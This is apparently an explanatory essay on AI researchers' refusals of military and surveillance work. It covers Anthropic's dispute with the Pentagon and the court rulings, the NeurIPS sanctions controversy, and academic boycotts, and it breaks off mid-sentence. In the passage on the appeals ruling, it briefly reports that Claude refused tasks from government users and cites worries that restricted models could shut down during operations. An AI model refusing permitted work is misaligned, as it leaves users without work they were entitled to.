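In 2018 iFlytek, a Chinese speech recognition company that supplied the state, agreed to a five-year research partnership with MIT. In October 2019 the US government put iFlytek on the Entity List, which restricts exports to it, over its alleged role in abuses in Xinjiang. MIT ended the partnership in February 2020 after reviewing a planned project under stricter rules for foreign funding, Wired reported that April.

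iFlytek had been funding research at MIT, so the break cost the university money and the company a prestigious partner. The company kept its business in China and released its own language model, Spark, in 2023. The organisers of the Imperial College competition who dropped DeepGlint, another Chinese surveillance company, as a sponsor had similarly little hold over its sales. Universities can stop lending such companies their names, but police customers may not care. MIT also acted only after the US government had restricted exports to iFlytek, which makes it hard to credit the break to academic pressure alone.

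Microsoft had more direct influence because the state was using its services. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft investigated and announced in September that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. It said it does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians.

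Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia credit No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign by Microsoft workers, with helping bring about this change. The newspaper's investigation probably mattered at least as much, because it gave Microsoft specific evidence about one customer. This is the clearest case here of a refusal aimed at state surveillance. But the unit had reportedly moved its data out of Microsoft's cloud by then and planned to transfer it to Amazon's. Microsoft kept other business with the Israeli military, and there is no good evidence that the surveillance stopped.

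### Anthropic's two restrictions

Anthropic was already a military supplier when its dispute with the Pentagon began. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

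Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Government agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that this is currently lawful, so a promise to obey the law would not rule out mass surveillance. However, Anthropic's restriction on mass surveillance protected only Americans.

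On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a designation that lets the government exclude a supplier that might sabotage or manipulate its systems. He also warned he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

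The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so the government could have ended the relationship without these measures. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

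### The two court rulings

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one of the designations and blocked the wider bans, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government's stated justification was a four-page memo in which an official complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the company had no technical means of changing a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Two days after writing the memo, the official emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement, which Lin found difficult to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

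On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas held in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that he was also concerned that overly restricted models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

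The two courts interpreted some of the evidence differently. Katsas pointed out that Claude had refused tasks from government users. Lin found that, in one such incident, a public health agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Katsas also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. Lin found that an Anthropic executive had raised a question with a contractor, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

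The laws also differ. The one Lin considered is about sabotage by an "adversary", while the one before the appeals court refers to "any person". That difference may explain some of the disagreement over the designations, but not the opposite conclusions about free speech. The third appeals judge, Karen Henderson, dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

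On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling puts US businesses at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, since it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business.

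### What Anthropic's refusal achieved

The refusal did not get Anthropic the assurances it wanted, and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. By September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

The dispute put pressure on OpenAI, which had publicly supported Anthropic's two restrictions before signing its own deal. Some employees protested, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, told Beatrice Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain some guarantee against mass domestic surveillance, unlike Google's. But OpenAI had published only a small part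 of the contract, so other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

The government remained interested in Anthropic's technology. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model with advanced hacking abilities, and the National Security Agency had reportedly started using it. Anthropic had more bargaining power where it offered something the government could not easily get elsewhere, but the government still defended the designations in court.

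Other companies now have to consider the risk of similar treatment. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling increases uncertainty for contractors. A company can still turn down military work, but if it already supplies the Pentagon, insisting on conditions may be riskier than never having signed a contract.

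### The argument that AI researchers are implicated

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia argue that even researchers without military contracts share some responsibility for AI weapons. They use the scholar Michael Rothberg's idea of an "implicated subject", someone who contributes to or benefits from a harmful system without controlling it. The US military has funded AI research since the 1960s, and the companies that now employ many of the field's researchers also sell technology to armed forces. Researchers help develop this technology and receive salaries, grants and status in return. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia think people in this position should use what influence they have to change the system, though they do not want to assign guilt.

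They also reject the idea that basic research is separate from its military uses, citing a study of US Defense Department grant announcements from 2007 to 2023. The study found that even basic research programmes could favour proposals that served military objectives. Some announcements asked for long-term relationships with the department or for training that would prepare students to work in defence. A mathematician with such a grant might never work on a weapon but could still help the military recruit students and stay in contact with her field.

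Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia therefore recommend looking for civilian government grants, money from professional societies and foundations, or crowdfunding. They advise researchers who cannot avoid military funding to examine how their work serves military aims and to consider ways to sabotage those aims through collective action. Sabotage goes much further than turning down a grant and could seriously endanger a junior researcher's career.

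The evidence about funding supports the claim that researchers are involved, but it doesn't show that refusing would reduce harm. Whether it would depends on whether someone else would do the work, and how well. The recommendation to avoid military funding is also much broader than Anthropic's restrictions, because it could rule out a project to protect hospitals from cyberattacks. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia write that they consider killing a human being a "profound, unrepairable harm". People who believe that some wars of self-defence are justified would need another reason to refuse all military work.

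### The case for military collaboration

Supporters of military AI argue that democracies need capable armed forces and should not depend on their suppliers' approval. Researchers in democracies can usually refuse military work more safely than researchers in authoritarian states. If many researchers in democracies refused, they might weaken their own countries without slowing rival states. This is a serious objection to refusing all military work, but it has less force against a ban on mass domestic surveillance, because a country could accept that ban and still defend itself against an invasion.

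The Pentagon's supporters also object to suppliers setting conditions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that a supplier the military depends on creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Commanders do need to know what a system will do, but written restrictions agreed in advance create less uncertainty than a right to object during an operation. The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for some time before it demanded their removal.

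Another argument against refusal is that it leaves the work to less careful people. Palantir did take over Maven, but that alone doesn't show that it handled the work worse than Google would have. The 2026 contracts are better evidence. Google's agreement advises against using its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons without proper human control, but Beatrice Nolan reported that experts say this does not bind the Pentagon. Bullock reads the agreement as also requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that prevent lawful uses the government wants. Anthropic's departure therefore left the Pentagon with at least one supplier that had accepted weaker limits.

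But careful people who stay may not have much influence either. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, wrote that Google could not veto how the military used its models. Even Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it had no technical means of enforcing its usage restrictions. The argument for staying is strongest when researchers can inspect a project and stop their part of it if the customer breaks the rules. Without those powers, they may make a system more accurate but have no say in whom it targets.

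### Who can afford to refuse

Anthropic could risk losing its Pentagon contract because it had many other customers and enough money for a long court case. A small company that depended on the same contract might have had to accept the government's terms or close. Professors with permanent posts can also refuse more easily, since they can often apply for other grants and keep their salaries if a project ends. The more than 50 signatories of the KAIST letter gave up little, because the boycott didn't threaten their jobs and they withdrew it within days.

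Refusing is much harder for a doctoral student whose supervisor has military funding, because leaving the project could mean losing a salary and several years of work. Foreigners may also lose the right to stay in the country. An employee on an American H-1B work visa who resigns generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country. A senior colleague who refuses risks far less.

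Collective action can spread some of these risks. About 4,000 people signed the 2018 letter at Google and helped to change the company's decision. Most kept their jobs, and only around a dozen are known to have resigned. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. But the DeepMind researcher who spoke to Beatrice Nolan in 2026 and criticised Google's deal asked to remain anonymous, and large layoffs had made it riskier to be known as a troublemaker.

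Researchers in authoritarian states can face far worse consequences. The Soviet Union, for example, imprisoned dissident psychiatrists. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work, which gives officials a legal basis for demanding cooperation. A researcher at a police laboratory may be able to choose another topic or make a quiet excuse to avoid a project, but protesting in an open letter would be much more dangerous. Foreign colleagues therefore cannot assume that people who stay silent support the work. Moving abroad may be the safest way to refuse, but it requires a foreign university willing to offer the researcher a place.

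## Government sanctions applied to AI publishing

In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS announced that they could not accept papers from institutions under US sanctions. They linked to a government database that included Chinese surveillance companies such as Megvii and CloudWalk. NeurIPS was trying to obey the law, not to punish surveillance, but the rule went much further than the law required. Chinese scientific bodies called for a boycott, and NeurIPS apologised and narrowed the rule four days after publishing it.

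### Three American lists

The US government restricts dealings with foreign organisations through several lists, some much stricter than others. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) maintains the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list. Americans and American organisations must freeze the assets of anyone on it, and may not trade with them or provide them with services. The NeurIPS Foundation, a non-profit registered in California, must follow these rules.

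A separate Treasury list covers companies that the US government links to China's military. According to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the dispute, this list only stops Americans from trading the companies' publicly listed securities and does not cover academic services. The Commerce Department keeps the Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it.

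OFAC's public search tool covers both Treasury lists, so a company can appear in the results even if the Treasury bans only the purchase of its shares or bonds. NeurIPS linked to this tool in March.

### When reviewing a paper counts as a service

OFAC enforces these sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which exempts information and informational materials, so Americans can generally import and publish a finished article by a sanctioned author. The exemption does not clearly cover the work reviewers and editors do on an article before publication.

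The US Treasury ruled that American journals needed government permission to edit papers from Iran and other countries under embargo, but reversed the ruling in 2004, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. Journals run by IEEE, the American engineering association, could then continue to review and copyedit papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. According to a timeline in Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), standard peer review and copyediting were allowed, but substantially rewriting or restructuring a paper, or writing it with a sanctioned author, could be a prohibited service.

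Under that guidance, a reviewer could tell an engineer in Tehran that her proof had a gap, and a copy editor could correct her English. But an American editor who filled the gap for her would be taking a legal risk.

It is less clear whether the same guidance protects someone who reviews a paper from an organisation on the SDN list. The 2004 decision concerned authors in embargoed countries, while the SDN list names particular people and organisations. No court has ruled on the question. The closest precedent is a 2024 settlement in which OFAC accepted that letting sanctioned people speak at a public conference was not a prohibited service. OFAC attached several conditions, including no payments and no technical assistance. Peer review goes further than hosting a speaker, because reviewers suggest improvements that authors then make.

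NeurIPS cautiously treats reviewing, editing and publishing as services. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* describes the resulting ban on SDN-listed organisations as a hard legal limit, but also calls the status of peer review a grey area. These views are difficult to reconcile, because if ordinary peer review is not a service, an American conference could probably review a paper from a listed organisation, though it could not take the organisation's registration fee. Still, a non-profit has little to gain from testing this in court.

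### IEEE's ban on Huawei reviewers

In 2019 the Commerce Department put the Chinese technology company Huawei on the Entity List, and IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers. The ban also deprived IEEE of some unpaid reviewers.

The legal worry about Huawei employees reviewing papers was that they would see technical work before publication, because export controls are meant to keep certain technology from reaching a listed company. At NeurIPS, the worry was about the help reviewers would give authors, because Treasury sanctions are meant to stop Americans from doing business with a listed party at all.

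IEEE soon lifted the ban, after the Commerce Department clarified that peer review was not a controlled service under the export rules, which explicitly exempt fundamental research. The news agency AFP, in The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference*, attributes the reversal to strong opposition from Chinese academics. Both accounts are plausible, since the protests gave IEEE a reason to resolve the dispute quickly and the clarification made it legally safe to do so.

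The Treasury issued no such clarification in 2026. The NeurIPS foundation changed its own view of what the law required, and could change it again under a more nervous board or a stricter Treasury.

### Five days in March 2026

NeurIPS published its handbook on Monday 23 March with a new eligibility rule. The rule stated that US law prohibited the foundation from providing services to "individuals representing sanctioned institutions", so it could not accept or publish their submissions. It linked to OFAC's general search tool. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), the database included dozens of Chinese entities, among them major telecom firms, Megvii and CloudWalk, and the rule appeared to exclude their collaborators too. A university researcher who had written a paper with someone at one of these companies could have had that paper rejected.

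On Wednesday 25 March the China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society, called on Chinese researchers not to submit papers or serve as reviewers or area chairs. The Chinese Association of Automation made a similar appeal. Some people refused individually. Caixin named two Tencent researchers who had turned down senior roles and Jiang Nan, a professor at the University of Illinois, who declined to review for the first time since 2020.

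NeurIPS posted a vague response on X on 26 March, without apologising. The same day, Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced that she would not review for the conference. The Transmitter reported that she had no connection with any listed institution or sanctioned country, but thought the policy harmed researchers because of "arbitrary determinations by the U.S. government".

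On 27 March 2026, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest professional body for scientists and engineers, stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026. It redirected the funds to Chinese conferences and to international ones that respected Chinese scholars' rights. CAST also condemned the conference for bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", according to Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*.

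News reports often made CAST's other measure sound broader than it was. AFP wrote that CAST would no longer recognise papers accepted by NeurIPS that year. CAST's *Statement* (2026) bars researchers applying for CAST project funding from listing these papers as representative achievements. CAST still recognises the papers' academic influence if the relevant Chinese societies have evaluated them fairly. A university could presumably still count a NeurIPS paper towards a promotion, although a cautious one might follow CAST's example.

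NeurIPS apologised later that Friday, blaming a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers and denying that it had ever meant to go beyond its legal duties (NeurIPS, 2026). It also replaced the link and rewrote the rule. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* now excludes anyone on the SDN list, along with any person or institution that the conference "reasonably believes" represents or is affiliated with someone on the list. The conference accepts submissions from those whom the government classes as "Non-SDN". The corrected page still places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury, which casts doubt on how carefully the legal details were checked.

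### Which companies the rule excluded

Press reports differed on who was affected. Yicai (2026) wrote that NeurIPS had excluded institutions on the Entity List, which is separate from the SDN list and maintained by a different department. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* named Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC as effectively banned. An AI-generated summary on Caixin's page described both companies as being on the SDN list, along with SenseTime, Megvii and the camera maker Hikvision.

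The summary is almost certainly wrong about Huawei and SMIC. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* places them on the Treasury's securities list, and the sequence of events supports this. Baptista reported for Reuters that NeurIPS had previously banned only organisations on the SDN list, and that the March rule expanded the ban. If Huawei had been on the SDN list, NeurIPS would already have banned it, and narrowing the rule to that list would not have let it back in.

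Megvii and CloudWalk are probably in the same position as Huawei. The Wire China said they were in the broad database without specifying which list they were on, but it treated the reversal as ending the apparent ban on Chinese companies. If so, both companies, which make facial recognition, can submit papers to NeurIPS under the corrected rule.

Universities also had reason to worry. AFP reported that US agencies have sanctioned the Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang University, although Caixin's summary mentions no Chinese university on the SDN list. A researcher in Harbin who read the March rule could reasonably have concluded that NeurIPS would reject her paper regardless of its topic.

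### Why NeurIPS gave way

The boycott probably sped up the apology, which came two days after the CCF's call, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The March rule was stricter than the law required, so NeurIPS could correct it without breaking the law. Researchers outside China also objected. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, told The Transmitter that the original policy would have been "pointless and self-destructive".

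The threat to withhold reviewing was serious because NeurIPS had grown quickly. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. The 2025 conference needed more than 20,000 reviewers and over 1,600 area chairs, nearly all of them volunteers. NeurIPS does not publish their nationalities, so outsiders cannot tell how many might have withdrawn.

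*The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* argues that losing reviewers is worse than losing papers, because a conference that receives fewer papers can accept a larger share of them. This is only partly right, because if Chinese researchers had withdrawn as both authors and reviewers, there would also have been fewer papers to review. The worst case for the organisers was that many Chinese researchers would still submit papers but refuse to review.

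Some critics wanted NeurIPS to move outside the United States. The main conference is in Sydney this year, but the foundation is still bound by US law. Even a foundation registered elsewhere would have to consider its American reviewers and organisers, who are not allowed to provide services to listed organisations. Yasser Roudi, a professor at King's College London who was born in Iran, suggested that NeurIPS could at least say whether it had asked OFAC for an exemption.

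### China's share of AI papers

Chinese researchers could make a credible threat because they now write a large share of the field's papers. The size of that share depends on the counting method. Suppose three authors in Beijing and one in Toronto, all educated in China, write a paper together. Counting by corresponding author assigns the whole paper to one country, while counting by affiliation makes it three-quarters Chinese. A count of papers with at least one author based in China includes it in full, and a count by education treats all four authors as Chinese-trained.

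| Papers | What was counted | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| ACM articles, 2025 | Corresponding authors based in China | 40% |
| NeurIPS 2025, accepted papers | Papers with researchers who had studied in China | About half |
| ICLR 2026, posters | Author affiliations | About 40% |
| ICLR 2026, talks | Author affiliations | About 30% |
| IJCAI 2026, submissions | Papers submitted from China | More than 60% |

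The first figure comes from the director of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a New York-based society that published about 40,000 articles in 2025. He told The Wire China that the Chinese figure had doubled since 2020. This covers all of computer science, so it is only a rough guide to AI.

The NeurIPS estimate comes from *The Economist*'s analysis of a sample of papers. It includes people who took their first degree in China and now work in California. CAST has no grants to withhold from most of them, so the estimate is a poor measure of what the Chinese societies could have taken away. However, Jiang Nan's refusal in Illinois shows that some researchers abroad were willing to join in.

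Affiliations are a better measure. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) of the AI World project collected author affiliations for all accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers. According to The Wire China, their count showed that China had overtaken the United States and Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the largest contributor. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* gives mainland Chinese institutions only 12% to 15% of accepted papers, which is hard to reconcile with China ranking first unless the figure covers only some of the leading universities.

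AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) reports that Chinese institutions had the larger share of posters at ICLR, while US institutions led in the more prestigious talks, for which the conference selects only 4% of papers. China's advantage is therefore strongest in volume. Volume matters for filling a conference and staffing its reviews, but losing American authors would probably hurt the conference's reputation more than losing Chinese authors would.

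A large AI conference that lost its Chinese authors would lose a big part of its programme, whereas the World Psychiatric Association could carry on much as before when the Soviet psychiatric society resigned in 1983. Chinese researchers are also underrepresented in running NeurIPS relative to what they contribute. The NeurIPS foundation's 2025 board had no member from a mainland Chinese institution, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*, although the 2026 organising committee includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group.

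### After the apology

The apology did not immediately end the dispute. The Wire China reported in April that CAST was keeping its measures in place and that national scientific bodies had approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making the events more competitive. Authors had until May to submit to NeurIPS. One researcher at a Chinese university had not decided whether to submit, partly because his co-authors worked for different institutions with different priorities. A former area chair said many of his peers would not submit because they feared that submitting would seem "politically incorrect" in China and harm their careers.

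It is unclear whether the CCF or CAST has since changed its position. According to Caixin's summary, the CCF had called for a boycott unless NeurIPS changed the rule, so the correction gave it a reason to drop that call. CAST did not name any change that would lead it to restore funding for this year's conference, but its measures apply only to NeurIPS 2026 and may lapse.

NeurIPS 2026 opens in Sydney on 6 December, and there is still no public count of submissions or accepted papers by country. The AI World team published its 2025 analysis during that year's conference, so a comparable figure may follow soon. But a fall in Chinese papers would be hard to interpret, because visas, travel costs and competing conferences also affect where people submit.

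There is some indirect evidence that Chinese researchers did not abandon the conference. Liu Tie-Yan, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, is one of the 13 invited speakers. He is the first scholar working at a mainland university or research institute to give an invited talk at the main venue, according to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal. However, one prominent speaker is weak evidence of what thousands of ordinary authors did.

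Another conference, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), offers a rough test of the CCF's influence. The CCF had downgraded it from category A to B, and Chinese universities use these categories in promotions. Authors in China still submitted more than 4,000 papers to IJCAI 2026 and had 541 accepted, according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a report by the Chinese technology site 雷峰网. The report concludes that people may have overestimated how much the CCF's ratings affect where researchers submit. However, a lower rating is much milder than a call for a boycott, and it does not suggest that submitting a paper is unpatriotic.

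The strong Chinese presence at ICLR in April is weaker evidence. PulseAugur's *China leads AI conference paper submissions amid US tensions*, a machine-written news summary, treats it as a sign that the NeurIPS dispute had not deterred Chinese researchers. But researchers had submitted their ICLR papers months before the dispute began.

### Legal lists and ethical judgement

NeurIPS keeps its eligibility rule separate from its code of ethics, and the two can give opposite results. Under the March rule, NeurIPS could have rejected a harmless proof unread because the mathematician who submitted it worked at Huawei. Software for sorting faces by ethnic group would have been eligible for review if it came from a police college that wasn't on any of the lists. Ethics reviewers might then have objected to the software because it breaks the code's rule on surveillance.

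The difference arises because organisers apply a sanctions list to institutions, without needing to read the paper, whereas ethics reviewers judge the paper, normally without knowing which institution it came from. A surveillance company's paper on a general method for training neural networks could easily satisfy the code. Whether a conference should accept that paper is an ethical question that neither rule was designed to address.

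The US government sometimes lists companies out of concern about repression, as it did when it put iFlytek on the Entity List. But it also uses its lists against drug traffickers, militants and companies it connects with a rival's armed forces. A conference that adopts a whole list adopts all these aims. It also leaves removals to officials in Washington, so a company that stopped selling to the police could remain excluded for years.

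These lists also do not help against misuse by the government that writes them. The NeurIPS code could in principle apply to a paper written for an American police force, but the US Treasury will not put that force on the SDN list.

NeurIPS could not resolve all of the Chinese objection by changing a link, because CAST also complained that one country's unilateral sanctions determined who could take part in international science. Xuan, in Singapore, welcomed the correction but still disliked academic publishing being "subject to unilateral U.S. control". The U.S. government still decides whom the rule affects, although the corrected version affects fewer people.

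### A sanction of the profession's own

To act against surveillance, NeurIPS could exclude companies that sold ethnicity recognition to the police, whatever their country. This would be fairly easy to administer. Authors must keep their affiliations, including part-time consulting, up to date on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions, so the organisers could check them without revealing the authors to reviewers. Some authors might conceal a connection with a company, but NeurIPS already threatens to reject papers if profiles are out of date.

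Deciding which companies to exclude would be much harder. NeurIPS would need evidence about products and customers, a way for companies to challenge it, and someone independent to check whether sales had stopped. The organisers didn't have to do this work when they used the sanctions list, which may be one reason conferences find it easier to apply the law than to make ethical judgements about institutions.

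The March dispute is weak evidence about whether such a rule would survive. NeurIPS quickly gave up a restriction that it said it had never intended, and it might defend a deliberate one for longer. Xuan's objection to arbitrary decisions by the US government also would not apply to a rule based on published evidence about a company's sales. CAST might still oppose the rule as political, but it would have to defend selling Uyghur alarms to the police instead of defending Chinese scientists as a group.

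NeurIPS could still expect strong opposition. Chinese researchers could again refuse to review, and some would probably join a boycott out of caution even if they disliked the companies. A rule that covered every co-author would affect many people with no part in surveillance. Excluding only papers that the companies funded or their employees wrote would reduce this problem but not remove it.

The dispute provides no evidence about the effect on surveillance. NeurIPS withdrew the broad rule well before the submission deadline in May, so Megvii and CloudWalk never had a paper rejected under it. Even under a lasting ban, they could still read everyone else's papers. A ban might make recruitment harder, since ambitious researchers want to publish at the best conferences, but a company could get around this by letting its staff publish in China.

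## Excluding a whole country's scientists: arguments and measured effects

A rule against companies that sell Uyghur alarms would leave most Chinese researchers free to publish at NeurIPS. An academic boycott is much broader, because participants refuse to deal with a country's scientific institutions, whatever they work on. Scientists boycotted Germany and its allies after the First World War and South Africa under apartheid, and since 2022 many research organisations have cut ties with Russian institutions. Researchers have measured how cutting these ties affected science, but not whether it changed what any government did.

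### The argument for a boycott

Supporters of a boycott usually argue in four steps:

1. Universities and research institutes serve the state, for example by training officials, doing military research or defending its policies in public.
2. Foreign partners give these institutions money, knowledge and prestige.
3. It is wrong to keep helping an institution that supports serious abuse, so foreign researchers should withdraw.
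4. Their withdrawal may also put pressure on the government to stop.

Except for the moral claim that it is wrong to help, these claims are empirical, and their truth varies between countries and even between departments. Orlova (2026), in *Transformation of Science and Education in Russia under Sanctions 2022–2026*, reports that several dozen Russian university rectors published a letter supporting the war in Ukraine. The letter is good evidence that those universities publicly supported the government, but little evidence of what a chemist at one of them thinks or does.

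The moral argument for a boycott is about avoiding complicity, so it holds even if the boycott has no effect on the government. Someone who only wants to exert pressure, though, should drop a boycott that doesn't work. Campaigners often rely on both arguments, which makes it hard to say what would count as failure.

### Objections and replies

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP), which defends academic freedom in the United States, argued in detail against academic boycotts in 2006. In 2005, a British lecturers' union had voted to boycott two Israeli universities, Bar-Ilan and Haifa, but it reversed the decision within about a month. According to the AAUP's *On Academic Boycotts*, the union had asked its members to respond to a call from about sixty Palestinian organisations to boycott all Israeli academic institutions. The call exempted Israeli academics who opposed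 their state's "colonial and racist policies".

The AAUP objected that a boycott punishes teachers and researchers who have no part in the government's policies. Supporters can reply that they are boycotting institutions and that individual researchers remain free to work together. This is only partly convincing, because a scientist's salary, equipment and visa often depend on an institution.

A boycott can also hurt the government's critics by cutting them off from colleagues abroad. Exempting them, as the Palestinian organisations proposed, means testing people's political opinions, which the AAUP found unacceptable. An exemption could also endanger researchers in a repressive country, who might have to declare their opposition publicly to qualify. Defenders of the Palestinian call replied that a struggle for freedom may temporarily restrict a freedom that only some people enjoy. That reply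 is stronger when the people suffering the abuse ask for the boycott. In South Africa, Black academics and a minority of their white colleagues did so, according to UCU Commons' *Universities, solidarity and international boycotts*.

The outside world also knows much less about Russia, Orlova writes, because Russian sociologists, economists and historians, with rare exceptions, no longer attend international conferences or do joint research with Western colleagues. Foreign boycotts are only part of the cause. In Dezhina's 2022 survey, reported in *Confrontation or Obscurity?* (2024), some Russian researchers said their own institutions had banned communication with foreign colleagues.

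Critics also accuse boycotters of choosing targets for political reasons. The AAUP asked in 2006 whether anyone would want to boycott Chinese universities, which also restrict academic freedom. Ignoring one government's abuses doesn't make it wrong to oppose another's, but it makes a boycott easier to dismiss as hostility towards a rival, much as CAST dismissed the NeurIPS rule as "political hegemony".

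### Two organisations' positions

The International Science Council brings together more than 250 scientific unions, academies and research councils. Its statutes include a principle of freedom and responsibility in science. According to the International Mathematical Union's *The Principle of Freedom and Responsibility in Science*, science requires freedom of movement, association, expression and communication, equitable access to data and other resources, and responsibility. A boycott restricts several of these freedoms, but its supporters can appeal to the requirement of responsibility.

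The International Science Council (2024) does not endorse boycotts as a general rule. Its governing board will consider exceptions when there are "clear and systemic violations of human rights", and it accepts that individual academics may refuse to collaborate for reasons of conscience. The position doesn't specify what evidence the board would need or how an exception would end.

In August 2024, the AAUP dropped its opposition to academic boycotts. Its *Statement on Academic Boycotts* (2024) calls them "legitimate tactical responses" to conditions that are incompatible with the mission of higher education. It holds that academics should be free to join or refuse without punishment. The 2006 report and the 2024 statement both quote Nelson Mandela's remark that a boycott may be right in some cases and "unwise and dangerous" in others.

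The Academic Engagement Network argued in its *Response to the AAUP's “Statement on Academic Boycotts”* (2024) that boycotts contradict open inquiry and that the change would legitimise boycotts of Israeli universities. The AAUP answered in its *State of the Profession* that it was defending academics' ability to judge a tactic's risks and benefits for themselves.

The new policy is narrower than this dispute suggests. Under it, a boycott should target only institutions that violate academic freedom or the rights on which it depends. It should not involve political tests or target individual scholars for publishing, lecturing or collaborating on research. Boycotters who followed these conditions could end a joint degree or an exchange agreement, but could hardly reject a paper because of its author's employer.

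### German science after the First World War

The strongest evidence of damage to science comes from the break between Allied and German scientists that began with World War I. In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals, 14 of them Nobel laureates in science, signed a manifesto supporting Germany's military actions. After the war, Allied scientists founded the International Research Council, which kept scientists from Germany and its allies out of international associations and meetings. Germany had sent 70 delegates to the 1912 International Congress of Mathematicians, but had none at the congresses of 1920 and 1924. The boycott officially ended in 1926.

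In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied how the war and the boycott affected research. They combined worldwide lists of university scientists from 1900 and 1914 with papers from 160 leading journals, Nobel Prize nominations and the text of 2.5 million American patents.

Scientific knowledge moved less freely between the opposing camps during and after the First World War. Date stamps in Harvard's library show that one German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war, 500 days in 1917 and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. The share of citations going to recent research from the enemy camp, compared with research from home, fell by about 85%. Citations to enemy research from before the war did not fall disproportionately. This suggests that scientists mostly didn't know about the new work, since a political refusal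 to cite the enemy would probably have affected older papers too.

The economists then asked whether lost access had made scientists less productive. Some fields had relied heavily on enemy research before the war and others had not, so they compared changes in output between them. In simplified form, the model is:

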